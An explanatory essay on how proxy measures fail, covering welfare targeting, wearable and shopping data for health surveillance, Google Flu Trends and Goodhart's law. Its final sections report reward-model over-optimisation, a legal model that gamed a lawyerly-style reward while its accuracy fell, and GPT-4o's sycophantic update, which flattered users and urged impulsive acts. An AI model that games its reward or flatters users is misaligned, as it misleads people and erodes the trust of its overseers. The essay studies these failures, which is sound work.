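Even a perfect measure of household consumption can miss people who need help, because surveys usually divide the total by the number of household members, as though everyone got the same. Brown and colleagues examined how much this matters using nutrition data on about 350,000 women and young children in 30 African countries. According to van de Walle, the poorest fifth of households contained on average only 27.5% of underweight women, 25.5% of children who were too short for their age and 24% of those who were too thin for their height. If undernutrition were unrelated to household wealth, these figures would be around 20%, so perfect household targeting would do only slightly better than chance. The households were ranked by a wealth index, but ranking them by consumption gave similar results.

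Many undernourished people live outside the poorest households, partly because resources are shared unequally within households. The IMF article notes that a sizable proportion of the undernourished women and children lived with a male household head who was not underweight. But even when the researchers assigned every member the household's average nutritional status, many of the undernourished still lived outside the poorest households. Families in a poor area often face the same health risks whether or not they are poor themselves, and a cash transfer to the poorest of them won't remove those risks.

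Disability can make a household look richer than it is. Suppose two families each spend $100 a month, but one has to spend $30 of it on medicine and transport for a disabled child, leaving $70 for everything else. If the survey counts all spending as consumption, the two families look equally well off. Debt has a similar effect, because a family that borrows to buy food keeps its consumption steady while its finances get worse.

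Sudden shocks are hard to detect for the same reason. In the nine-country simulations, paying households that had suffered a drought, a flood or the death of livestock barely reduced poverty. These households may still have needed help, since a family that sells its last cow to keep eating may stay above the consumption line for months after losing its livelihood. According to Dietrich and colleagues, Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme expands when satellite measures of drought cross a threshold, before households have fallen into poverty. It therefore doesn't need to detect such losses family by family.

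South Korea uses unpaid bills to identify households that may be in crisis. In 2014 a mother and her two adult daughters died by suicide in Seoul's Songpa district after illness and lost work had left them without an income. The government then built a system that collects warning signs, such as missed health-insurance premiums and disconnected electricity or water, and sends local welfare offices lists of households that may be in trouble. Staff contact these households to offer help. The warning signs can appear before a family applies for help, and they reflect debts and sudden losses that a list of possessions would not.

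But an unpaid bill is also a proxy. Some people fall behind because they are disorganised or in dispute with a supplier, and others go hungry to pay on time. The family in Songpa left an envelope with money for their last rent and utility bills, so a search for arrears might not have found them.

Officials also have to be able to find the household that a signal identifies. In August 2022 another mother and two daughters were found dead in Suwon, south of Seoul, after a long struggle with illness and debt. They had missed more than a year of health-insurance premiums, and local officials had followed this up by visiting the family's registered address, in a different city, but found that they didn't live there.

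## Reading illness and wellbeing from sleep, shopping and searches

Someone with flu may sleep longer, buy cough medicine and look up her symptoms. Her watch, the shop's till and the search engine record this behaviour, and a model trained on such records infers illness from it.

Let p be the share of people who are ill, s the share of ill people who show some signal, and f the share of well people who show it anyway. Then:

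share showing the signal = f + (s − f) × p

A model that has learned s and f from past data can solve this for p. Suppose that in an ordinary week 40% of people with flu and 10% of everyone else have a raised resting heart rate. If 11.8% of the people wearing fitness trackers in a state have a raised rate, the model infers that 6% of all the wearers have flu.

The inference fails when something other than illness changes the signal. Suppose only 2% of wearers have flu, but a stressful week has raised the share of well people with a raised heart rate from 10% to 12%. About 12.6% of all wearers now have a raised heart rate, and a model still set to 10% for well people gives an estimate of 8.5% with flu. Recruiting more wearers wouldn't help, because the stressful week would affect their heart rates too.

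### How a watch estimates sleep

Sleep clinics use polysomnography, which records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone through the night. A technician then labels each 30 seconds as waking or as a stage of sleep. A watch or ring can't record brain activity, so the manufacturer's algorithm estimates sleep and its stages from movement and pulse. An accelerometer detects movement, and an optical sensor follows the pulse by shining light on the skin. The estimate is possible because people move less when they are asleep and their heart rate changes from one stage of sleep to the next. Most manufacturers don't reveal how their algorithms work.

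*A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) compared watches and wristbands with polysomnography in 62 adults, who each spent one night in a laboratory in Antwerp. All six devices recognised more than 90% of the time people were asleep, but only 29% to 52% of the time they were awake. Someone lying still in the dark produces much the same readings awake or asleep. The Garmin Vivosmart 4 recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after people first fell asleep, while polysomnography recorded 42.

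Error rates like these matter most for people who sleep badly. Suppose a watch recognises 95% of sleep and 40% of waking time, and two people each spend eight hours in bed. The watch shows seven and a quarter hours of sleep for the person who sleeps seven, and more than six and a half for the person who sleeps five. It overstates sleep more for the worse sleeper, just as a proxy means test overstates the consumption of the poorest households.

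A device can also be right on average but wrong about most of its users. In Schyvens and colleagues' Antwerp study, the Fitbit Sense overestimated sleep by only 6 minutes on average, but the range covering 95% of its errors ran from about two hours too short to two and a quarter hours too long. *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (Robbins, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with sleep stages. The Oura ring recorded an average of 95 minutes of deep sleep, exactly matching polysomnography, but the two agreed poorly on each person's deep sleep, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Fitbit scored 0.36 and the Apple Watch 0.13. Some of the disagreement may come from polysomnography itself, since two trained technicians scoring the same night agree only about 80% of the time.

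Robbins and colleagues tested 35 healthy people who spent eight hours in bed at night. They recommend further tests on poor sleepers and night-shift workers, who may be especially likely to buy a tracker.

### Nine hours of sleep, three meanings

Even a perfect count of hours slept would not measure how rested or healthy someone is. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* notes that people vary widely in how much sleep they need, and that studies have linked both short and long sleep to poor health. A score that always rises with hours slept is therefore wrong for at least some long sleepers.

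Suppose three people's watches each show nine hours of sleep. The first is a nurse on night shifts who slept through her day off after a week of short, broken daytime sleep. She may need a better rota. The second is a new father who got up five times with the baby and lay awake in between. Many devices struggle to detect brief awakenings, according to *Beyond the Sleep Lab*, and his watch counted much of this as sleep. He needs somebody else to take the baby for a night. The third has depression, slept the full nine hours and woke up exhausted. Long sleep can be a symptom of depression, and he may need treatment.

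A system that treats eight hours as enough would classify all three as getting enough sleep. Asking how rested they feel might identify the father and the man with depression, but it would not tell those two apart, and it could miss the nurse if she were asked on the one day she feels fine. Someone would also have to ask about their lives.

Tracking sleep can also make it worse. *Orthosomnia* (2017), by the psychologist Kelly Glazer Baron and her colleagues, describes three patients and coins the title word for an unhealthy preoccupation with perfect sleep data. Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* retells their stories. Mr R, aged 39, decided that he felt tired and irritable only after nights of less than eight hours. He went to bed each night anxious about whether his tracker would show eight hours in the morning, although nobody was paying him for recorded sleep,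 as some reward schemes do. Ms B, aged 27, spent a night in a sleep laboratory, which found that she had plenty of deep sleep. She asked why her Fitbit showed that she was sleeping poorly.

All three patients spent increasing amounts of time in bed to raise their totals, which is the opposite of what sleep therapists advise. A likely reason, given by Pham (2026) in an article also titled *Orthosomnia*, is that sleep depends partly on not trying, so monitoring it and working at it can keep a person awake. But the third patient, aged 69, benefited from his tracker. It helped lead to a diagnosis of sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing, and he came off his sleeping pills.

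Three cases can't show how common the harm is. Trials give a better idea of the average effect, at least for people who already have insomnia. *Effectiveness of Wearable Digital Therapeutics in Improving Sleep Outcomes* pools 16 randomised trials with 910 participants. Programmes based on wearables slightly reduced the time people took to fall asleep, and participants reported sleeping a little longer, but the overall severity of their insomnia did not improve significantly. A clinic that judged such a programme by minutes of sleep might call it a success even though its patients were hardly better off.

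### Flu in five states

Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of people, so data that are unreliable for one user may still be good enough to follow an epidemic. Radin, Wineinger and colleagues tested this in *Harnessing wearable device data to improve state-level real-time surveillance of influenza-like illness* (2020), using records from 200,000 American Fitbit users between March 2016 and March 2018. They focused on 47,249 users in California, Texas, New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania who wore the device consistently.

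For each week, the researchers counted the users whose resting heart rate was well above their own average and who, according to the study's abstract, also had increased sleep. Medical Xpress' *Real-time flu prediction may be possible using wearable heart rate and sleep* (2020), which reproduces the journal's press release, gives a looser rule, that sleep had not fallen by more than half a standard deviation, but elsewhere reverses the cut-off. Even the looser rule would leave out many people whose heart rate had risen because they were sleeping badly.

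The researchers wanted to predict the weekly rate of flu-like illness in five states, as published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Their baseline model used the CDC's rate from three weeks earlier. Adding the share of Fitbit users with abnormal readings raised the correlation between predicted and published rates by an average of 0.12. The improvement ranged from 6.3% to 32.9% across the states, and the final correlations were between 0.84 and 0.97.

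This is a worthwhile gain, but it depends on how late the official figures are. They take one to three weeks to arrive, and a baseline that included last week's rate would probably have been harder to beat. The CDC's rate is also an imperfect label, because it is based on visits to doctors and misses people who stay at home when they are ill. The Fitbit users had an average age of 43 and were probably richer than most Americans, so the model might need changes before it worked elsewhere.

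An epidemic can also disrupt the signals used to track it. *Vital Signs During the COVID-19 Outbreak* used wearable data from 19,960 people in Wuhan and four nearby cities. During lockdown, people slept longer but less well, were less active and had lower heart rates. A system that used raised heart rates to detect illness could therefore have underestimated it just as the outbreak became serious.

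### Cough medicine and deaths in England

Shops record purchases immediately, without asking customers anything. Dolan, Goulding and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the value of integrating national longitudinal shopping data*, used over 2 billion transactions from a British high-street retailer to predict deaths from respiratory disease. The data covered 2,354 shops from March 2016 to March 2020, and the model made weekly predictions 17 days ahead for 314 local authorities in England.

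A model using only the week of the year and the number of residents over 65 had an R² of 0.71. A model with weather, deprivation, housing and other local information reached 0.76. Adding sales of cough, cold and throat medicines raised this to 0.78 and cut the average error from 2.49 to 2.39 deaths per area per week.

Dolan and colleagues argue that these figures understate the value of sales data. To protect privacy, the official dataset reported every weekly death count below five as five, which hid much of the variation in small areas. In the 41 areas that had at least five deaths every week, adding sales data raised R² from 0.63 to 0.70 overall, and from 0.58 to 0.69 between November and February, when hospitals most need a forecast. But these areas probably have large or elderly populations, so the result may not carry over to smaller places.

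The people buying cough medicine are probably not the ones who die. Sales from 24 days before a death were more useful to the model than sales from 17 days before. Dolan and colleagues suspect that the sales reflect a growing risk in the community, such as a spreading infection, though they had no data on individuals to check this. If they are right, a healthy 30-year-old who buys cough syrup is at little risk herself, but her purchase adds to a useful warning about her town, where an 85-year-old neighbour who has bought nothing may be in danger.

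The main model used shop totals, which the retailer had not linked to customers. Loyalty cards link purchases to people, and the researchers used 2.7 million of them in an earlier national model to work out how far ahead to predict. *Using machine learning to investigate self-medication purchasing in England* (Davies, Green and Singleton, 2018) used card records for about 10 million customers. A health service might be tempted to use such records to look for individuals in need, and would then need to consider who is missing from them.

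Loyalty card records omit people who have no card, shop elsewhere or can't afford the retailer's prices. The retailer in Dolan and colleagues' study had more shops in towns than in the countryside. Someone who gets all her medicine on prescription may leave no trace either. A worse problem arises when a healthy woman buys cough medicine for her housebound father on her own card, because the record then omits him and makes her look ill.

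A forecast for a whole area can still work despite many of these gaps. As with helpline calls, the trend is useful if the share of people missing from the data stays steady. Sales data in fact improved the forecasts most in the most deprived quarter of areas, raising R² from 0.77 to 0.81. But the system has no basis for a prediction about an individual who is missing from the data.

Area forecasts can go wrong when everybody changes their shopping at once. In March 2020 the model with sales data predicted that deaths would rise, and the model without it predicted a fall. The sales may have reflected real infections, but people were also reportedly stocking up on medical supplies because of news about Covid, which would have raised medicine sales even in towns with no infections. The data end that month, when England went into lockdown, so the researchers couldn't test which explanation was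 right.

### Google Flu Trends

Google had run into this problem years earlier. In 2008 it launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from what people typed into its search engine. As *Social media* describes, the company tracked 50 million common searches in each US state and compared each one with the CDC's figures for flu-like illness. It combined the 45 that matched best and fitted a simple equation:

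log odds of a flu-like visit = β₀ + β₁ × log odds of a flu-related search

The log odds of a share q is log(q ÷ (1 − q)), and β₀ and β₁ are constants that Google estimated from past seasons. The flu estimates came out one or two weeks before the CDC's and at first seemed 97% accurate. Google eventually published them for 29 countries.

The first serious failure of Google Flu Trends was an underestimate. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the system missed the first US wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic in 2009. Google recalibrated it, and it tracked the second wave better. In the winter of 2012–13 it put the peak three weeks late and far too high. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of flu-like doctor visits was more than double the CDC's.

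*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) made two main criticisms. The first was of "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace conventional data collection. Among 50 million searches, some will match past flu seasons by coincidence. Searches for ski hire, for example, rise every winter whether or not anyone is ill, and would be no help with a pandemic that began in spring. The second concerned "algorithm dynamics", meaning that the search engine and the ways people use it keep changing, so an equation fitted to old searches may not suit new ones.

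News coverage probably also contributed to the overestimates. When flu is in the headlines, healthy people look it up. This raises f in the equation at the start of this section, and a model with a fixed f counts the extra searches as extra illness. Google's enormous number of users did not reduce this error, because the same headlines reached so many of them.

Lazer and colleagues thought the errors were largely avoidable. The CDC's reports were late but reliable, and Google could have used them to keep correcting its estimates. The Fitbit study took this approach from the start by including the CDC's earlier figures in its model.

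Some researchers think the system's reputation is worse than it deserves. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* points out that the most widely cited study of its errors followed an unusual season in which they were much larger than before. That is a fair point about the worst figures, but Lazer wrote that the system had been overshooting by wide margins for three years, and unusual seasons are when people most need a warning system to work. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

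Public-health agencies in 2025 and 2026 still rely mainly on reports from clinics, laboratories and hospitals. Many also test sewage for viruses, which can detect infections even in people who don't search online, buy anything or see a doctor. Researchers now mostly present digital traces as a supplement to these sources. *Artificial intelligence in infection surveillance*, a 2025 review, is enthusiastic about combining data from wearables with official records, and reports improvements in correlation of up to 32.9%. This figure appears to be the best of the five state results from the 2020 Fitbit study, so it may not be new evidence.

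### From a region to a person

The invented flu figures from earlier show how differently the same signal performs at the two levels. Suppose 10,000 people in a state wear trackers, and 40% of those with flu and 10% of the rest have a raised heart rate. About 1,060 wearers have a raised heart rate when 2% have flu, rising to about 1,180 when 6% have it. Chance typically moves the count by only about 30, so officials could see the rise clearly and put more staff on hospital wards.

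Now suppose they use the same data, which tracked the epidemic well, to try to help the 1,180 people individually. Only 240 of them have flu, so the inclusion error is 80%. Another 360 people with flu have normal readings, so the exclusion error is 60%.

| | 2% have flu | 6% have flu |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers with a raised heart rate | 1,060 | 1,180 |
| Of these, people with flu | 80 | 240 |
| People with flu but a normal heart rate | 120 | 360 |

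The difference arises because officials following a trend need only the change in the total. The 940 or so well people with raised heart rates barely distort the trend, because their number hardly changes from week to week and the model subtracts it. A nurse deciding whom to visit would need to know which of the people with raised heart rates are well, and she doesn't.

Real signals may be weaker than this. Evidation, a health-data company, reports in *Influenza surveillance using wearable mobile health devices*, a summary of its own research, that the average rise in heart rate during flu-like illness peaked at only 0.18 standard deviations. Researchers who want to detect flu in individuals therefore tend to collect more than sensor data. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning to Detect Influenza Using Wearable Sensor Data*, Fitbit users also answered daily questions about symptoms, and those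 who reported certain symptoms took a flu test that a laboratory analysed.

Whether a weak signal is useful for an individual depends on what the service does with it. In the example, a person's chance of having flu rises from 6% to 20% once the service knows her heart rate is raised. That could justify texting her to ask whether she has a fever, which would barely inconvenience her if she is well. It would not justify sending her antiviral drugs, and a normal reading would be a poor reason to turn away someone who says she feels ill.

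Dolan and colleagues suggest a more promising way to connect the two levels. Doctors already know from medical records which of their patients have asthma or chronic lung disease. When medicine sales point to a dangerous few weeks in an area, the health service could remind those patients to take their medication and ask their care teams to check on them. Nobody would have to guess a person's health from her shopping. The researchers haven't tested the idea, and it would still miss people with undiagnosed lung disease.

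## The mathematics of optimising a proxy

When an agency helps the people with the highest scores, it picks partly for need and partly for error. Let V be what the agency cares about, whether that is how badly a person needs help or how much welfare a policy produces. Let U be the proxy, equal to V plus an error. If V and the error are independent and each follows a bell curve, then among cases with a given score:

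average V = mean of V + (U − mean of U) × var(V) ÷ [var(V) + var(error)]

Here var means variance, the usual measure of spread. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so cases that score 3 above the mean are on average only 1.5 above it in V, and the other 1.5 is due to luck.

Stricter selection widens the gap between the score U and V. Suppose V and the error both have a standard deviation of 1. The top 10% of cases by score average 2.5 above the mean in U and 1.2 above it in V. For the top 1%, the figures are 3.8 and 1.9. Selecting the top 1% with a perfect measure would give an average of 2.7 in V, so the error lowers the V of the selected cases, but their average V still rises as the agency becomes more selective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that if this were the only effect, increasing the proxy would always increase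 the true objective too.

This effect is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, recommends Bayesian reasoning, which here means shrinking each score towards the mean by the fraction in the formula. If every case has the same error variance, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged and the agency helps the same people. It can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose V has variance 1, a woman scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and a man scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The best estimate of V is 1.5 for her and 2.0 for him, so he should go first. Yamin's rule for dividing a cash budget uses the same idea.

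### Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures

Selecting by any inexact measure selects for the measure's error as well as for the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, the first of their four variants of Goodhart's law. For example, a welfare office that ranks families by how little they ate last week will pick some who are always short of food and some who had one bad week.

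In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, the developers of a sleep app might study people who sleep five to eight hours a night and find that each extra hour goes with better health. If the app then urges users towards eleven hours, it applies that finding outside the range the developers studied. They may have fitted a straight line to a curve, or the relationship between sleep and health may really change beyond some point. In either case, the original data would have looked fine. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

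Causal Goodhart begins when the agency intervenes. Suppose missed school days are a reliable sign of trouble at home, and a council starts fining parents for absences. Attendance may go up while life at home stays the same. The fines also make absences a less reliable warning, because some children in trouble now come to school every day. A proxy that is good for finding people who need help can therefore be useless for judging whether the help worked.

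Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a health service pays a counselling firm for every client whose distress score falls within a month, the firm can sign people up on their worst day. Many would have felt better a month later anyway, so the firm earns money from the regressional effect without falsifying anything. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together like this.

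### Staff hours and the work nobody counts

The selection formula assumes that the proxy contains all of V, plus some noise, but many proxies leave out part of V. For example, suppose an agency divides 100 staff hours between answering calls (x hours) and visiting people at home (y hours), and its computer system logs only the calls. Each extra hour on either task does less good than the one before, so a simple model of welfare is √x + √y. The proxy is √x.

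| Hours on calls | Hours on visits | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A manager who starts with 20 hours on calls and follows the proxy does some good at first, because the agency was neglecting the phones. An evaluator who compared the first two rows would find that the proxy and welfare rise together, and might recommend moving more hours to calls. Beyond 50 hours on calls, each further shift reduces welfare, although the proxy keeps rising. Moving the last hour adds 0.05 to the proxy and takes one point away from the good that visits do.

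Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value and always want more of. Resources are limited, so once the budget is spent, raising one attribute means lowering another. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and an optimiser pushes it as high as the budget allows. Their example is a recommendation system that divides limited space and attention between advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. Whichever two of these they put into the proxy, total utility ended up lower than it began. The staff-hours example uses the same equations with two attributes instead of four.

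Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If the agency still had one hour of visits left, it could raise the proxy by switching that hour to calls, so it would not have finished optimising. They add that this result isn't surprising and may not be bad, since some neglected things don't matter much.

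By the second theorem, optimising any proxy that omits something will leave welfare below any given level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, compactness means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually bring this about, because the measured attributes eventually add very little while the losses elsewhere continue.

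In the staff-hours example, welfare stops falling at 10 because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on visits. Suppose instead that total neglect is a disaster, and let welfare be ln x + ln y. Welfare is then 7.8 with an even split, 4.6 with one hour of visits and about zero with 36 seconds of visits, and it falls without limit as the time spent on visits approaches zero. The budget and the manager's decisions are the same in both cases. How much harm a missing attribute can do therefore depends on what happens to people when nobody attends to it at all, which is much worse for a child in danger than for a pavement.

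The theorem depends on other assumptions too. If every hour did the same good wherever the agency spent it, welfare would be x + y, or 100 for any split, and optimising the proxy would not reduce it. If calls and visits had separate staff who couldn't swap, the number of visits would stay constant and any gain on calls would be a real gain. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising it to cover the attributes that currently matter most can secure steady improvement, provided the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between revisions. In the example, that person would reward calls until the hours were evenly split and then stop.

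*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a proof by Wang and Huang that when others judge an agent on a limited set of measures, and the agent optimises those measures, it must under-invest in the qualities the measures omit.

A proxy can also go wrong by including something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a little credit for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose a housing team gets 100 points for each person it houses, which takes 50 days of work, and 5 points for each needs assessment, which takes one day. Housing people earns 2 points a day and assessing them earns 5. A team that maximised its points would do only assessments and house nobody, even though each placement earns 20 times as many points as an assessment. The designer probably meant the 5 points as mild encouragement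 to do assessments, which are useful.

### Why the shape of the error matters

A proxy that leaves nothing out can also have a different kind of error. Suppose a need score is exactly right for 99,900 people out of 100,000, but a software fault adds 10 points to the scores of the other 100, who are chosen at random. Need follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the agency helps the 10,000 people with the highest scores, their average need is 1.7 above the mean. If it helps only the top 1,000, the average is 2.4 above the mean. But the top 100 all have faulty scores, so their average need is no higher than that of 100 people picked at random.

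This fault affects one person in a thousand, so it would barely show up in a check on the whole population. The harm depends on how far down the list the agency goes. If the agency capped the scores so that the top 1,000 people tied, then filled the 100 places by lottery among them, the average need of those helped would rise back to 2.4.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that something similar happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The bell curve is light-tailed. The chance of being more than 5 standard deviations above its mean is about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of being more than 10 above is effectively zero. If instead the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x², then it is 1 in 25 for an error above 5 and still 1 in 100 for one above 10.

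An extremely high score must come from high V, a high error or both. When both are light-tailed, the top scores usually combine some of each, so higher scores keep bringing higher V. When the error has a much heavier tail than V, a very large error is a far more likely explanation than exceptional V, so the cases at the very top have ordinary V. Kwa and colleagues show that, as the threshold rises, average V then falls back to its level with no selection. If the errors are independent of V and have light enough tails, average V instead rises without limit, provided V has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports an even worse result when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, with higher scores among the top ones going with lower values of the goal.

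These results suggest more caution about totals with no ceiling, such as medical spending or numbers of calls, than about survey answers on a scale of 1 to 5. They don't show that any particular welfare score has a heavy-tailed error. To find out, an agency would need accurate measurements of need for people at the very top of its list, where it has the fewest cases.

All of these results assume that the error has nothing to do with V, which is often false. The hospital's cost score understated illness most for the sickest patients. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If V and the error follow a joint bell curve, the fraction in the selection formula becomes:

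[var(V) + cov] ÷ [var(V) + var(error) + 2 × cov]

where cov is the covariance between V and the error, negative if the score tends to understate need among the neediest. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider cases in which V varies more than the error, and there the fraction is always positive. But if the error varies more, it can turn negative. With a variance of 1 for need, 4 for the error and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25. People who score 3 above the mean then have needs 0.75 *below* it, and selecting the highest scorers is worse than choosing at random. No heavy tail is necessary. This could happen where the people in most trouble leave the fewest records.

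Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a "benign" case, in which errors are normally distributed. As selection gets stricter, the average need of the people selected keeps rising, but the correlation between score and need among them shrinks towards zero. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 in the whole population and about 0.30 in the top 1%. An auditor who looked only at the people receiving help might wrongly conclude that the score was nearly worthless, even though those people had far greater need than average.

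In their most pessimistic example, the error is heavy-tailed and depends on V, with the largest errors going to the cases with the lowest V. As selection gets stricter, average V falls to its minimum. A lighter tail makes it fall faster in this example, the opposite of what the work on independent errors would suggest. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing who the errors fall on as well as the shape of the error.

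Some errors in a proxy do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that overstates everything by the same amount. It still ranks every option correctly, so choosing the highest is still right, although an agency with a fixed cut-off would help too many people. In other cases, a proxy is fairly safe to optimise if large errors are rare and unrelated to need, and if nothing important that it omits competes for resources with what it measures.

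### Over-optimisation in trained models

AI developers can measure the effects of optimising a proxy, because they can run the same training many times and stop at different points. To train a chatbot, they commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a "reward model" to predict the choice. The reward model's score is a proxy for human judgement. The developers can then use best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest score, or reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

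Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the standard experiment on this in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. They called its score the gold reward. They used its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, then optimised chatbots against the smaller models and watched the gold reward. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy kept rising. Let d be the distance that the chatbot has moved from its starting point, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. The gold reward R followed these curves, where α and β are constants:

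best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so R declined more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger chatbot made almost no difference to when the decline began.

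Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart, which arises as the chatbot starts writing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The experiment also leaves out a gap that matters a great deal for welfare, because the gold reward stood for what people say they prefer, and what people prefer in a quick comparison may not be good for them.

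*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but by less each time. Gao and colleagues' formula implies something similar, because the benefit of k rounds of retraining grows with log k. Going from four rounds to eight therefore adds only as much as going from one to two.

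Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, because a chatbot can then get a high average score by very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous mistaken score, while staying close to the starting model. The scores from two openly available reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But their proof that the penalty works with light-tailed errors assumes that the errors don't depend on the quality of the answer, and they think the errors probably do.

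Recent experiments weaken the case for a single typical curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on choosing among a model's answers. They found conditions for four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a rise. A developer who waits for an improvement before watching for harm could therefore miss the harm.

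*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning against a proxy reward. The model seems to have got worse almost from the start of training. On 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Meanwhile, its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Its score for how lawyerly its answers looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

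| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

The first drop is only five questions and could be chance, but the drop over all three checkpoints is 14 questions. At step 45 the recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01, so by that measure the model had barely moved. This was one model with one reward, and a better reward might have produced a different curve, but the result does show that small movements aren't always safe.

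### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer has another easily measured proxy, whether users seem to like the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on heart emojis that users attach to responses. These are a sensible choice because they are plentiful, clearly positive, and correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users come back. But coming back is also a sign of approval, and people return to things that are bad for them.

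On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) raises concerns beyond false beliefs, reporting that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

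Training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could make flattery more likely. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer has the higher total, 7.4 to 6.6, if approval counts for 20% of the score, but the flattering answer leads by 7.2 to 6.8 if approval counts for 40%. Training favours the flattering answer once approval's weight passes one third, even though neither signal has become less accurate. The change may affect a great many conversations at once.

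Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, using ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could not have offered much protection, because it relied on approval, which the new reward had encouraged. The Allegheny developers had a similar problem when they used agency decisions to judge a score trained on agency decisions.

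This is good evidence that approval and benefit can diverge in a very widely used product. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Nobody outside the company could retrain the model with one change at a time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, since users may tire of flattery, but they can also be satisfied for years with advice that harms them.

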